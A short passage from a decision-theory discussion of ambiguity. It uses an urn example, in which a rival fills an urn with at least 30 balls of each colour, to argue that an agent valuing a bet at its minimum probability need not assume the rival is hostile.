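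But even when an opponent exists, the agent doesn't need to believe that he is hostile. Suppose a rival hears which colour the agent is backing and then fills the second urn, putting in at least 30 balls of each colour. The agent could adopt the law that the urn will hold exactly 30 balls of its colour, or the looser law that it will hold between 30 and 70. It values the bet at 0.3 under either law. If the rival is careless and puts in 45, only the looser law is true. Learning that the rival was lazy or kind would help the agent by raising the minimum, but learning that he was hostile wouldn't change its choice.
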